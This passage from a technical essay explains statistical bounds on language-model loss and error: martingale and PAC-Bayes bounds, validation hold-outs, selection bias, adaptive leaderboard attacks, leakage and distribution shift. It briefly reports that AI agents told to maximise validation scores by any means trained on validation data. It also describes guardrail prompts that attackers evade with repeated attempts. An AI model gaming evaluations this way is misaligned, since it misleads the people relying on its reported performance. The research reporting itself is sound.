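The bound in which Lotfi and colleagues let the smoothing vary by token avoids this problem. It makes no assumption about how the tokens depend on one another, but it bounds a different quantity. It uses an inequality Kazuoki Azuma published in 1967.

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on token i, and let Zᵢ be the expected loss on that token given the text before it, minus ℓᵢ. Given any earlier text, Zᵢ has mean zero, which makes the Zᵢ a *martingale difference sequence*. With smoothing, Zᵢ also lies in an interval of width b − a, so Hoeffding's lemma applies.

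Hoeffding's proof needed independence only to split the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Azuma's proof removes one token at a time, starting with the last. Given all the earlier tokens, the last one multiplies the expectation by at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8), which is the same factor as for an independent example. The same argument then applies to the token before it, and so on back to the first. For m tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ,

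average of E[ℓᵢ given the text before token i] ≤ average of ℓᵢ + (b − a)√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Lotfi and colleagues applied this to training data, where P(h) is the weight given to the model before training. The penalty for a large model shrinks as the number of tokens grows, so they obtained non-vacuous bounds for much larger models than before. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound was 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters compressed to 2 bits each. The bound for the version with 70 billion parameters was 6.39 bits per token. Uniform guessing would give 14.97.

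For a model fixed before the validation data, P(h) is 1 and the complexity term disappears. With 10 million tokens, the developer's margin is then 0.0086 bits, the same as before. The margin is now valid, but it applies to the expected loss over the contexts already in the sample, with each next token redrawn, rather than to the population loss. Documents of a kind that the sample missed don't affect this average, however high their losses.

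Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that their bounds still predict performance on new text. They note that many different tokens can follow a typical context, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by memorizing the original ones. They also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found correlations of 97.9 percent with accuracy and 99.1 percent with perplexity (another measure of prediction error) on other tasks. These correlations are fairly weak evidence, because almost any measure of quality improves with size within one family of models. The argument is more convincing for antibody design, one of their applications, because biologists often start from a known antibody and change a few of its amino acids, so performance on known contexts is close to what they need.

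### A variance-sensitive version

Azuma's inequality assumes the largest possible variance, as Hoeffding's does. David Freedman proved a counterpart of Bernstein's inequality for martingales in 1975, but it needs the variance of each token's loss given the preceding text, which nobody can observe. Finzi and colleagues replaced it with a quantity they can calculate. For each token, they compute the loss that the model itself would expect if the next token came from its own predictions. This depends only on the preceding text. If V is the average squared difference between the actual losses and these expectations, the margin is at most

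(b − a)C + 2√(VC),

where C is roughly (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m, plus some smaller terms.

For trained models, the main benefit is that the range is multiplied by C instead of √(C/2). Finzi and colleagues consider 1/9 a typical value for C. With that value and a range of about 11 nats, the term with C is 1.2 nats, compared with 2.6 from Azuma's inequality. They also measured the variance term on Pythia, a family of open models. Their fitted curve falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.30 at 10 billion, and levels off at 0.27.

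For a fixed model, the ln(1/P(h)) term again disappears. If the developer's token losses typically differed from the model's expectations by 3 bits, a sharper numerical version of the bound would give a margin of about 0.004 bits for 10 million tokens, half the margin from Azuma's inequality. But Finzi and colleagues' bound, too, covers only the contexts in the sample, and they leave open how performance on those contexts relates to that on whole new sequences.

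Neither token-level bound gives the developer much advantage on a validation set. Gaffke's bound, which treats each document as one example, has a margin of 0.011 bits, nearly as small as Azuma's, and it applies to new documents. Averaging over a document's tokens removes most of their random variation, so the document losses vary little. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that future bounds could use both the independence between documents and the dependence within them.

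### What holding data out costs

More validation examples mean fewer training examples, but when the training corpus is large, this has little effect on a language model's loss. Finzi and colleagues use an empirical formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, in which the part of the loss due to limited data is proportional to D^(−0.37), where D is the number of training tokens. Holding out 10 million tokens from a corpus of 9 billion would increase that part by about 0.04 percent, and holding out a tenth would increase it by 4 percent.

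The choice is harder when people have to label every example. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies models that judge whether prompts and responses are safe or unsafe. It adapts five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets, and calculates a PAC-Bayes bound at δ = 0.05 for each adapted judge from the same examples used to train it.

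The adaptations are extremely small, which keeps the penalty for description length low. LoRA-GT trains only a few numbers per layer and stores them at low precision. In one configuration, the trained numbers for a judge with 8 billion parameters take 80 bits. LoRA, a standard method for adapting large models, needs between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and its bounds were vacuous on all four datasets. LoRA-GT gave the lowest bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss function.

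Lamb and colleagues then held out between 0.1 and 50 percent of the training data and compared kl validation bounds with PAC-Bayes bounds from the full training set. For the zero-one loss, the results for LoRA-GT across the five judges were:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound | Share held out when validation became tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% | about 10% |
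| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% | about 10% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% | about 1% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% | always within 3 points |

With smaller shares held out, the PAC-Bayes bounds were lower than the validation bounds by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. But those validation sets were very small, since 1 percent of Egida is only eight examples. Validation became the better choice at around 80 held-out examples on Egida, 130 on OpenAI Moderation and 290 on Aegis.

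A rough calculation shows why so few held-out examples are enough. Each bit of description adds 0.69 to ln(1/δ), so 80 bits increase it from 3 to 58. At best, the 792 training examples in Egida then give a bound about as precise as one from 41 held-out examples.

The comparison also leaves out the advantage that validation does not require the developer to compress the adaptation. On Egida, the compressed standard LoRA judges had test errors of 9 to 11 percent, well below the 14 to 20 percent for LoRA-GT. If such a judge made 8 errors on 79 held-out examples, the kl bound would be about 20 percent and the Clopper–Pearson bound 17.5 percent. Both are far below 36 percent, the best PAC-Bayes bound for this dataset. A judge trained on only 90 percent of the data might be slightly worse, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

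Two adaptations with the same held-out error get the same validation bound, even if one is a thousand times longer. Lamb and colleagues object to this, but it is an advantage for someone deciding whether to deploy a particular judge.

They also compared two ways of choosing among nine LoRA-GT configurations for one judge. Choosing the lowest PAC-Bayes bound gave an average test error of 21.7 percent over the four datasets, and choosing the lowest error on a 10 percent validation set gave 20.9 percent. On Egida, the PAC-Bayes choice had a smaller PAC-Bayes bound than the validation choice (39 percent against 57 percent) but a higher test error (20 percent against 17 percent).

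Evidence from other small datasets is mixed. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) found PAC-Bayes bounds significantly tighter than both kl and exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds from held-out data when examples were scarce. Its networks have random weights, which double the number of parameters and make training and certification take more computation. In the experiments in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, with 30 to 60 examples, held-out data gave tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes, but only with the exact binomial bound. PAC-Bayes bounds could be about as tight as the kl bound. With a few dozen labelled examples, it is therefore worth calculating both kinds of bound on similar data before deciding how to use the examples. With several hundred, it is probably better to hold out around a hundred and use the exact binomial bound.

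After the evaluation, a developer may want to add the validation examples to the training set and retrain. The new model will probably be slightly better, but the bound applies only to the old one.

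## When the model or the sample breaks the assumptions

All the validation bounds so far require that the model not depend on the validation set and that the validation examples be drawn independently from the distribution of interest. Developers break the first requirement when they use validation results to choose between models, and the second when their examples repeat one another or differ from the data the model will receive in use. A wider margin can account for some of these problems, but others cause an error that stays the same size however many examples the developer collects.

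### Choosing the best of several models

Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints (copies of a model from different stages of training) and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. That loss is probably lower than the checkpoint's expected loss, because the checkpoint may have been chosen partly because the sample happened to favor it. If 100 classifiers all had a true error rate of 10 percent and made their mistakes independently, the lowest error rate on 10,000 examples would be about 9.25 percent. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for that classifier would be below 9.8 percent, which is less than its true error rate.

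The correction extends the reasoning behind two-sided bounds to K models. If each of K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ. Statisticians call this rule the *union bound*. When all the bounds hold, the winner's bound holds too, however the developer picked the winner. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all K models at once,

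L ≤ L̂ + (b − a)√(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 and a range of 1, going from one model to K = 100 raises the margin from 0.0122 to 0.0195, and a million models would raise it only to 0.0290. In the running example, 100 checkpoints raise Hoeffding's margin from 0.272 to 0.434 bits and Gaffke's from 0.011 to about 0.021. The list of models may depend on the training data, but not on the validation results. The models' errors don't need to be independent. Checkpoints from one training run make mostly the same errors, so the actual bias is probably smaller than the correction allows for.

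Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, suggest that this partly explains why deep learning generalizes, because developers search for a low validation error, which is hard to get by luck even from a very long list of models. Their bound is a version of Bernstein's inequality with ln(K/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For 10,000 examples, δ = 0.1 and 10¹² models, they report a margin of 6.94 percentage points, but the formula gives 7.94, and 6.94 is the value for 10⁹ models. Both figures are higher than necessary because the calculation allows a variance of 1, and the variance of a zero-one loss can't exceed 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.87 points for 10¹² models. Their more optimistic figure of 0.49 points assumes a standard deviation of 0.05 for every model on the list. For a useful classifier, this means an error rate of at most about 0.25 percent, which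 few developers could assume in advance.

The developer can avoid the correction by choosing the model on one part of the data and calculating the bound on the rest. Splitting the 10,000 examples equally gives a margin of 0.0173, compared with 0.0195 from using all of them for both steps. With Hoeffding's inequality, an equal split gives the smaller margin whenever K is more than 1/δ, which is 20 here.

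Gogulapati (2026) uses both methods in *ShiftGuard* for an image classifier that can decline to answer. He chose the checkpoint on 2,000 images, then used 1,000 others to test 315 preset rules for accepting a prediction, giving each rule a failure probability of 0.05/315. Even with no errors, a rule must accept at least 171 images before the test can show that its error rate on accepted images is below 5 percent. If he had tested only one preset rule, 59 would have been enough. With all 1,000 images, one rule met the 5 percent target and accepted 85 percent of the test images. With 250 images, two of the five scoring methods produced no rule that met the target.

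The union bound also allows Jawad and colleagues to certify their 20 guardrail prompts and select one on the same data. The prompts come from random resamples of the training data, so the list is complete before certification begins. Without the correction, a prompt could miss nine of the Deepset attacks instead of five and still meet the 10 percent target. A second union bound covers the choice of the prompt that lets through the most harmless traffic. With 1,000 harmless examples and a failure probability of 0.05, the chosen prompt's true pass rate could be up to 11.6 percentage points below that of the best certified prompt.

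The bias from selection is often small in practice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models in groups of 30 with randomly drawn settings. For each group, they compared the best test accuracy with the test accuracy of the model selected on separate validation data. The average difference was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, and up to 2.81 points on RTE, a language task with only 2,767 examples in total. When they tuned every architecture on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. But tuning one architecture on the test set and the others on validation data changed its rank in 18 of 40 cases, so a comparison is fair only if all the models are tuned the same way.

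Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the same effect for prompts, using 11 language models and questions in mathematics and law. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Much of this gap is not selection bias, because the reference is close to the average over all the shortlisted prompts. It assumes that the system picks a prompt at random, with only slightly better odds for the better prompts. They got a better estimate of the bias by picking the winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, which gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best prompt's original scores.

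### When each result shapes the next model

A developer who uses each model's validation loss to decide what to try next has no list of models in advance. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that K must then count every model the search could have reached, including those it never reached.

An attack by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, illustrates the difference. Suppose the correct labels are fair coin flips, so every classifier has an error rate of 50 percent on new data. The attacker can't see the 10,000 validation examples, but can submit classifiers and receive their validation error rates. The attack has three steps:

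1. Submit 1,000 classifiers whose answers are random guesses.
2. Reverse the answers of every classifier with a validation error above 50 percent.
3. Combine the 1,000 classifiers by majority vote.

After the second step, each classifier is right on about 50.4 percent of the validation examples. The majority vote combines these small advantages and is right on about 60 percent, so its validation error is 40 percent. A union bound over the 1,001 submissions gives an upper bound of 42.2 percent, which is below the true error rate of 50 percent. The correct K is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, because the attacker could have kept or reversed each of the 1,000 classifiers. With this K, the margin is 18.7 points and the bound holds.

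More data helps against this attack, but slowly. The vote's validation error depends on the ratio of submissions to examples, so protecting against ten times as many submissions takes ten times as many examples.

The remedy is to limit how much each answer reveals. *Thresholdout*, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares a model's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals little about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the comparison. Because of the noise, replacing one held-out example barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers, a property called differential privacy. A model that depends on the held-out data only through these answers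 cannot fit that data closely. Once the budget runs out, the developer needs new data.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that its guarantee requires a million examples for an error of 0.01, and that a participant with unlimited accounts could get around it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) attacked the Ladder by adding random features to a model one at a time and keeping those that improved the score. After ten steps, the mean squared error was about 0.4 on the leaderboard, while the expected error on new data was close to 1.

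Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, get a guarantee without adding noise by counting the possible sequences of feedback. In their version of the Ladder, the developer learns only whether each new model improves on the best so far. The search ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever comes first. The first model always counts as an improvement, so about 14 million possible sequences end with the seventh. Each sequence leads to one model, so the union bound applies with K equal to 14 million. With 5,000 examples and a total δ of 0.05, the two-sided margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

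The second guardrail method of Jawad and colleagues uses the same principle. It first calculates a bound on a new prompt's missed-attack rate from the training data. If this bound is above the target, the method rejects the prompt without using the certification data. Otherwise it calculates a second bound from the certification data. If the training bound is higher than the second bound, the method releases the training bound, which reveals only that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a rounded figure based on the certification data. The failure probability for each bound shrinks as the number of possible feedback sequences grows.

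Evidence from real benchmarks is more reassuring than the attacks. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings stayed the same, and differences between the old and new images largely explain the drop. A 2019 analysis of more than 100 competitions on the Kaggle platform also found little evidence of severe overfitting, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

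Allouah and Duchi question whether this extends to benchmarks that report several scores. They tested a majority-vote attack on four language model benchmarks, in which the attacker submitted thousands of random rules for dividing the questions between two models and then combined the successful rules. In one version, the leaderboard revealed a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The final combination ranked first on the reused questions, but not on held-out questions, in 88 to 100 percent of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in a single overall score, this happened in 1 to 76 percent of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem.

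Bertran and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary development, in which AI agents train and improve models on their own. When the agents saw only validation scores, their validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight datasets, after up to several hundred attempts. One-bit feedback worked at least as well as full scores. The researchers then gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. Some agents had trained on the validation examples.

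### Stopping when the bound looks good

A developer may keep the model fixed but collect validation documents until the bound is low enough. Hoeffding's inequality requires a sample size that doesn't depend on the losses, so its guarantee doesn't hold under this stopping rule. If the developer computes a normal 95 percent interval from all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true mean is about 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single check. With unlimited checks, a miss is eventually certain.

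For ten planned checks, a union bound with K = 10 is enough. For an unlimited number, the developer needs a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, … that hold together:

P(L ≤ U_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The developer can then stop at any time, for any reason, and even report the lowest bound so far.

Confidence sequences usually rely on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Let M₀ = 1, M₁, M₂, … be random quantities that are never negative, and suppose that the expected next value, given everything so far, is never above the current one. By Markov's inequality, the probability that M_t is at least 1/δ at one particular t is at most δ. Ville's inequality gives the same limit for the probability that this *ever* happens. The proof freezes the process at its current value when it first reaches or exceeds 1/δ. The frozen process stays at or above 1/δ after any crossing,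 and its expected value is still at most 1, so applying Markov's inequality to it limits the probability that a crossing ever happens.

The wealth in a betting bound is one such process. Another comes from Hoeffding's proof. With Yᵢ = L − ℓᵢ as before, let

M_t = exp(λ(Y₁ + … + Y_t) − tλ²(b − a)²/8).

By Hoeffding's lemma, each new example multiplies M_t by a factor with an expected value of at most 1. Ville's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

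L ≤ L̂_t + ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ(b − a)²/8 for every t,

where L̂_t is the average of the first t losses. If the developer chooses the λ that is best for 10,000 documents, the margin at 10,000 is 0.272 bits, exactly the same as Hoeffding's. At 5,000 it is 0.408 bits, compared with 0.385 for a sample size fixed in advance. Checking after every document therefore costs very little near the planned sample size.

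With a fixed λ, however, the margin never falls below 0.136 bits. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let λ shrink from one example to the next and weight each loss by its λ. If λ falls roughly as 1/√(t ln t), the margin shrinks almost as fast as √(ln t/t), which is slightly slower than the usual 1/√t. Confidence sequences cover one fixed model as the sample grows, whereas the reusable holdout covers a series of new models on the same sample.

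### Duplicated and leaked examples

A validation set with copies of the same document contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose there are m₁ copies of one document, m₂ of another, and so on, and the numbers of copies do not depend on the losses. The validation loss is then a weighted average of independent losses, and Hoeffding's proof gives the usual margin with n replaced by

n²/(m₁² + m₂² + …).

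If the developer's 10,000 documents were 5,000 distinct documents that each appeared twice, this number would be 5,000 and the margin would rise from 0.272 to 0.385 bits. One document that appeared 100 times, among 9,900 that appeared once, would have nearly the same effect. Deleting its 99 extra copies would reduce the margin to 0.274 bits.

Deleting copies is correct if they come from a mistake in collecting the data. But if a standard legal notice makes up 1 percent of the documents in use, about 100 of 10,000 independent draws will be that notice. These draws all count, and deleting them would change the distribution.

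A copy of a validation document in the training data does more damage, because the model then depends on the validation set. Suppose 5 percent of the developer's documents leaked into training and the model memorized them, so their losses fell from about 3 bits to almost zero. The validation loss would be 0.15 bits too low, while Gaffke's margin would be less than 0.02 bits, so the bound would almost certainly fail. A larger sample from the same source would not help, since about 5 percent of the new documents would probably have leaked too.

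*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes test data leakage as widespread among language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This correction may be too harsh, because a model might have answered some of the questions correctly even if it had never seen them.

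If the leak was random and the developer can identify the leaked documents, deleting them leaves a smaller but valid sample. If popular web pages were more likely to leak, the remaining documents would underrepresent them. Collecting documents newer than the model's training data is safer. Bertran and colleagues also suggest this for their own method, since a memorized validation set would bypass the method's limits on feedback.

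### Validation data that differ from deployment

Even a clean, independent sample supports a bound only for the distribution it came from. To limit the effect of a change, let d be the *total variation distance* between the validation and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Each distribution can then be split into a common part with weight 1 − d and a separate part with weight d. The common part adds the same amount to both expected losses. In the worst case, the separate part has a loss of a in validation and b in deployment, so

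deployment loss ≤ L + (b − a)d.

In the running example, changing 1 percent of the data can raise the expected loss by up to 0.22 bits. Allowing for this raises Hoeffding's bound from 3.272 to 3.495 bits and Gaffke's from 3.011 to 3.234. For Gaffke's bound, this allowance is 20 times the statistical margin. If the new documents replaced a random 1 percent of the old ones instead of the easiest 1 percent, they could raise the expected loss by at most about 0.19 bits. Without smoothing, the increase could be arbitrarily large.

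The developer can't estimate d from the validation set and has to use other information, such as the share of users who are new. Even careful attempts to repeat a sampling procedure can produce a large d. If differences between the images caused the entire drop of at least 11 points on ImageNet, the distance between the old and new test sets was at least 0.11.

Attackers can shift the distribution. Jawad and colleagues gave an attacker repeated attempts and counted an attack as missed if the guardrail allowed any of them. One prompt from a standard optimizer missed 37 percent of attacks when the attacker had one attempt and 80 percent when it had 40. A prompt certified for a 10 percent target missed at most 7 percent even with 100 attempts, but the certificate didn't guarantee that result because it covers only single attacks from the original distribution.

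A larger validation set doesn't reduce the allowance for a shift. With a million documents, Hoeffding's margin would fall to 0.027 bits, but a 1 percent shift could still add 0.22 bits. A small sample from deployment would help more. If 1,000 deployment documents had losses with the same average and spread as the developer's sample, Gaffke's margin would be about 0.06 bits, and the bound would apply to deployment directly.
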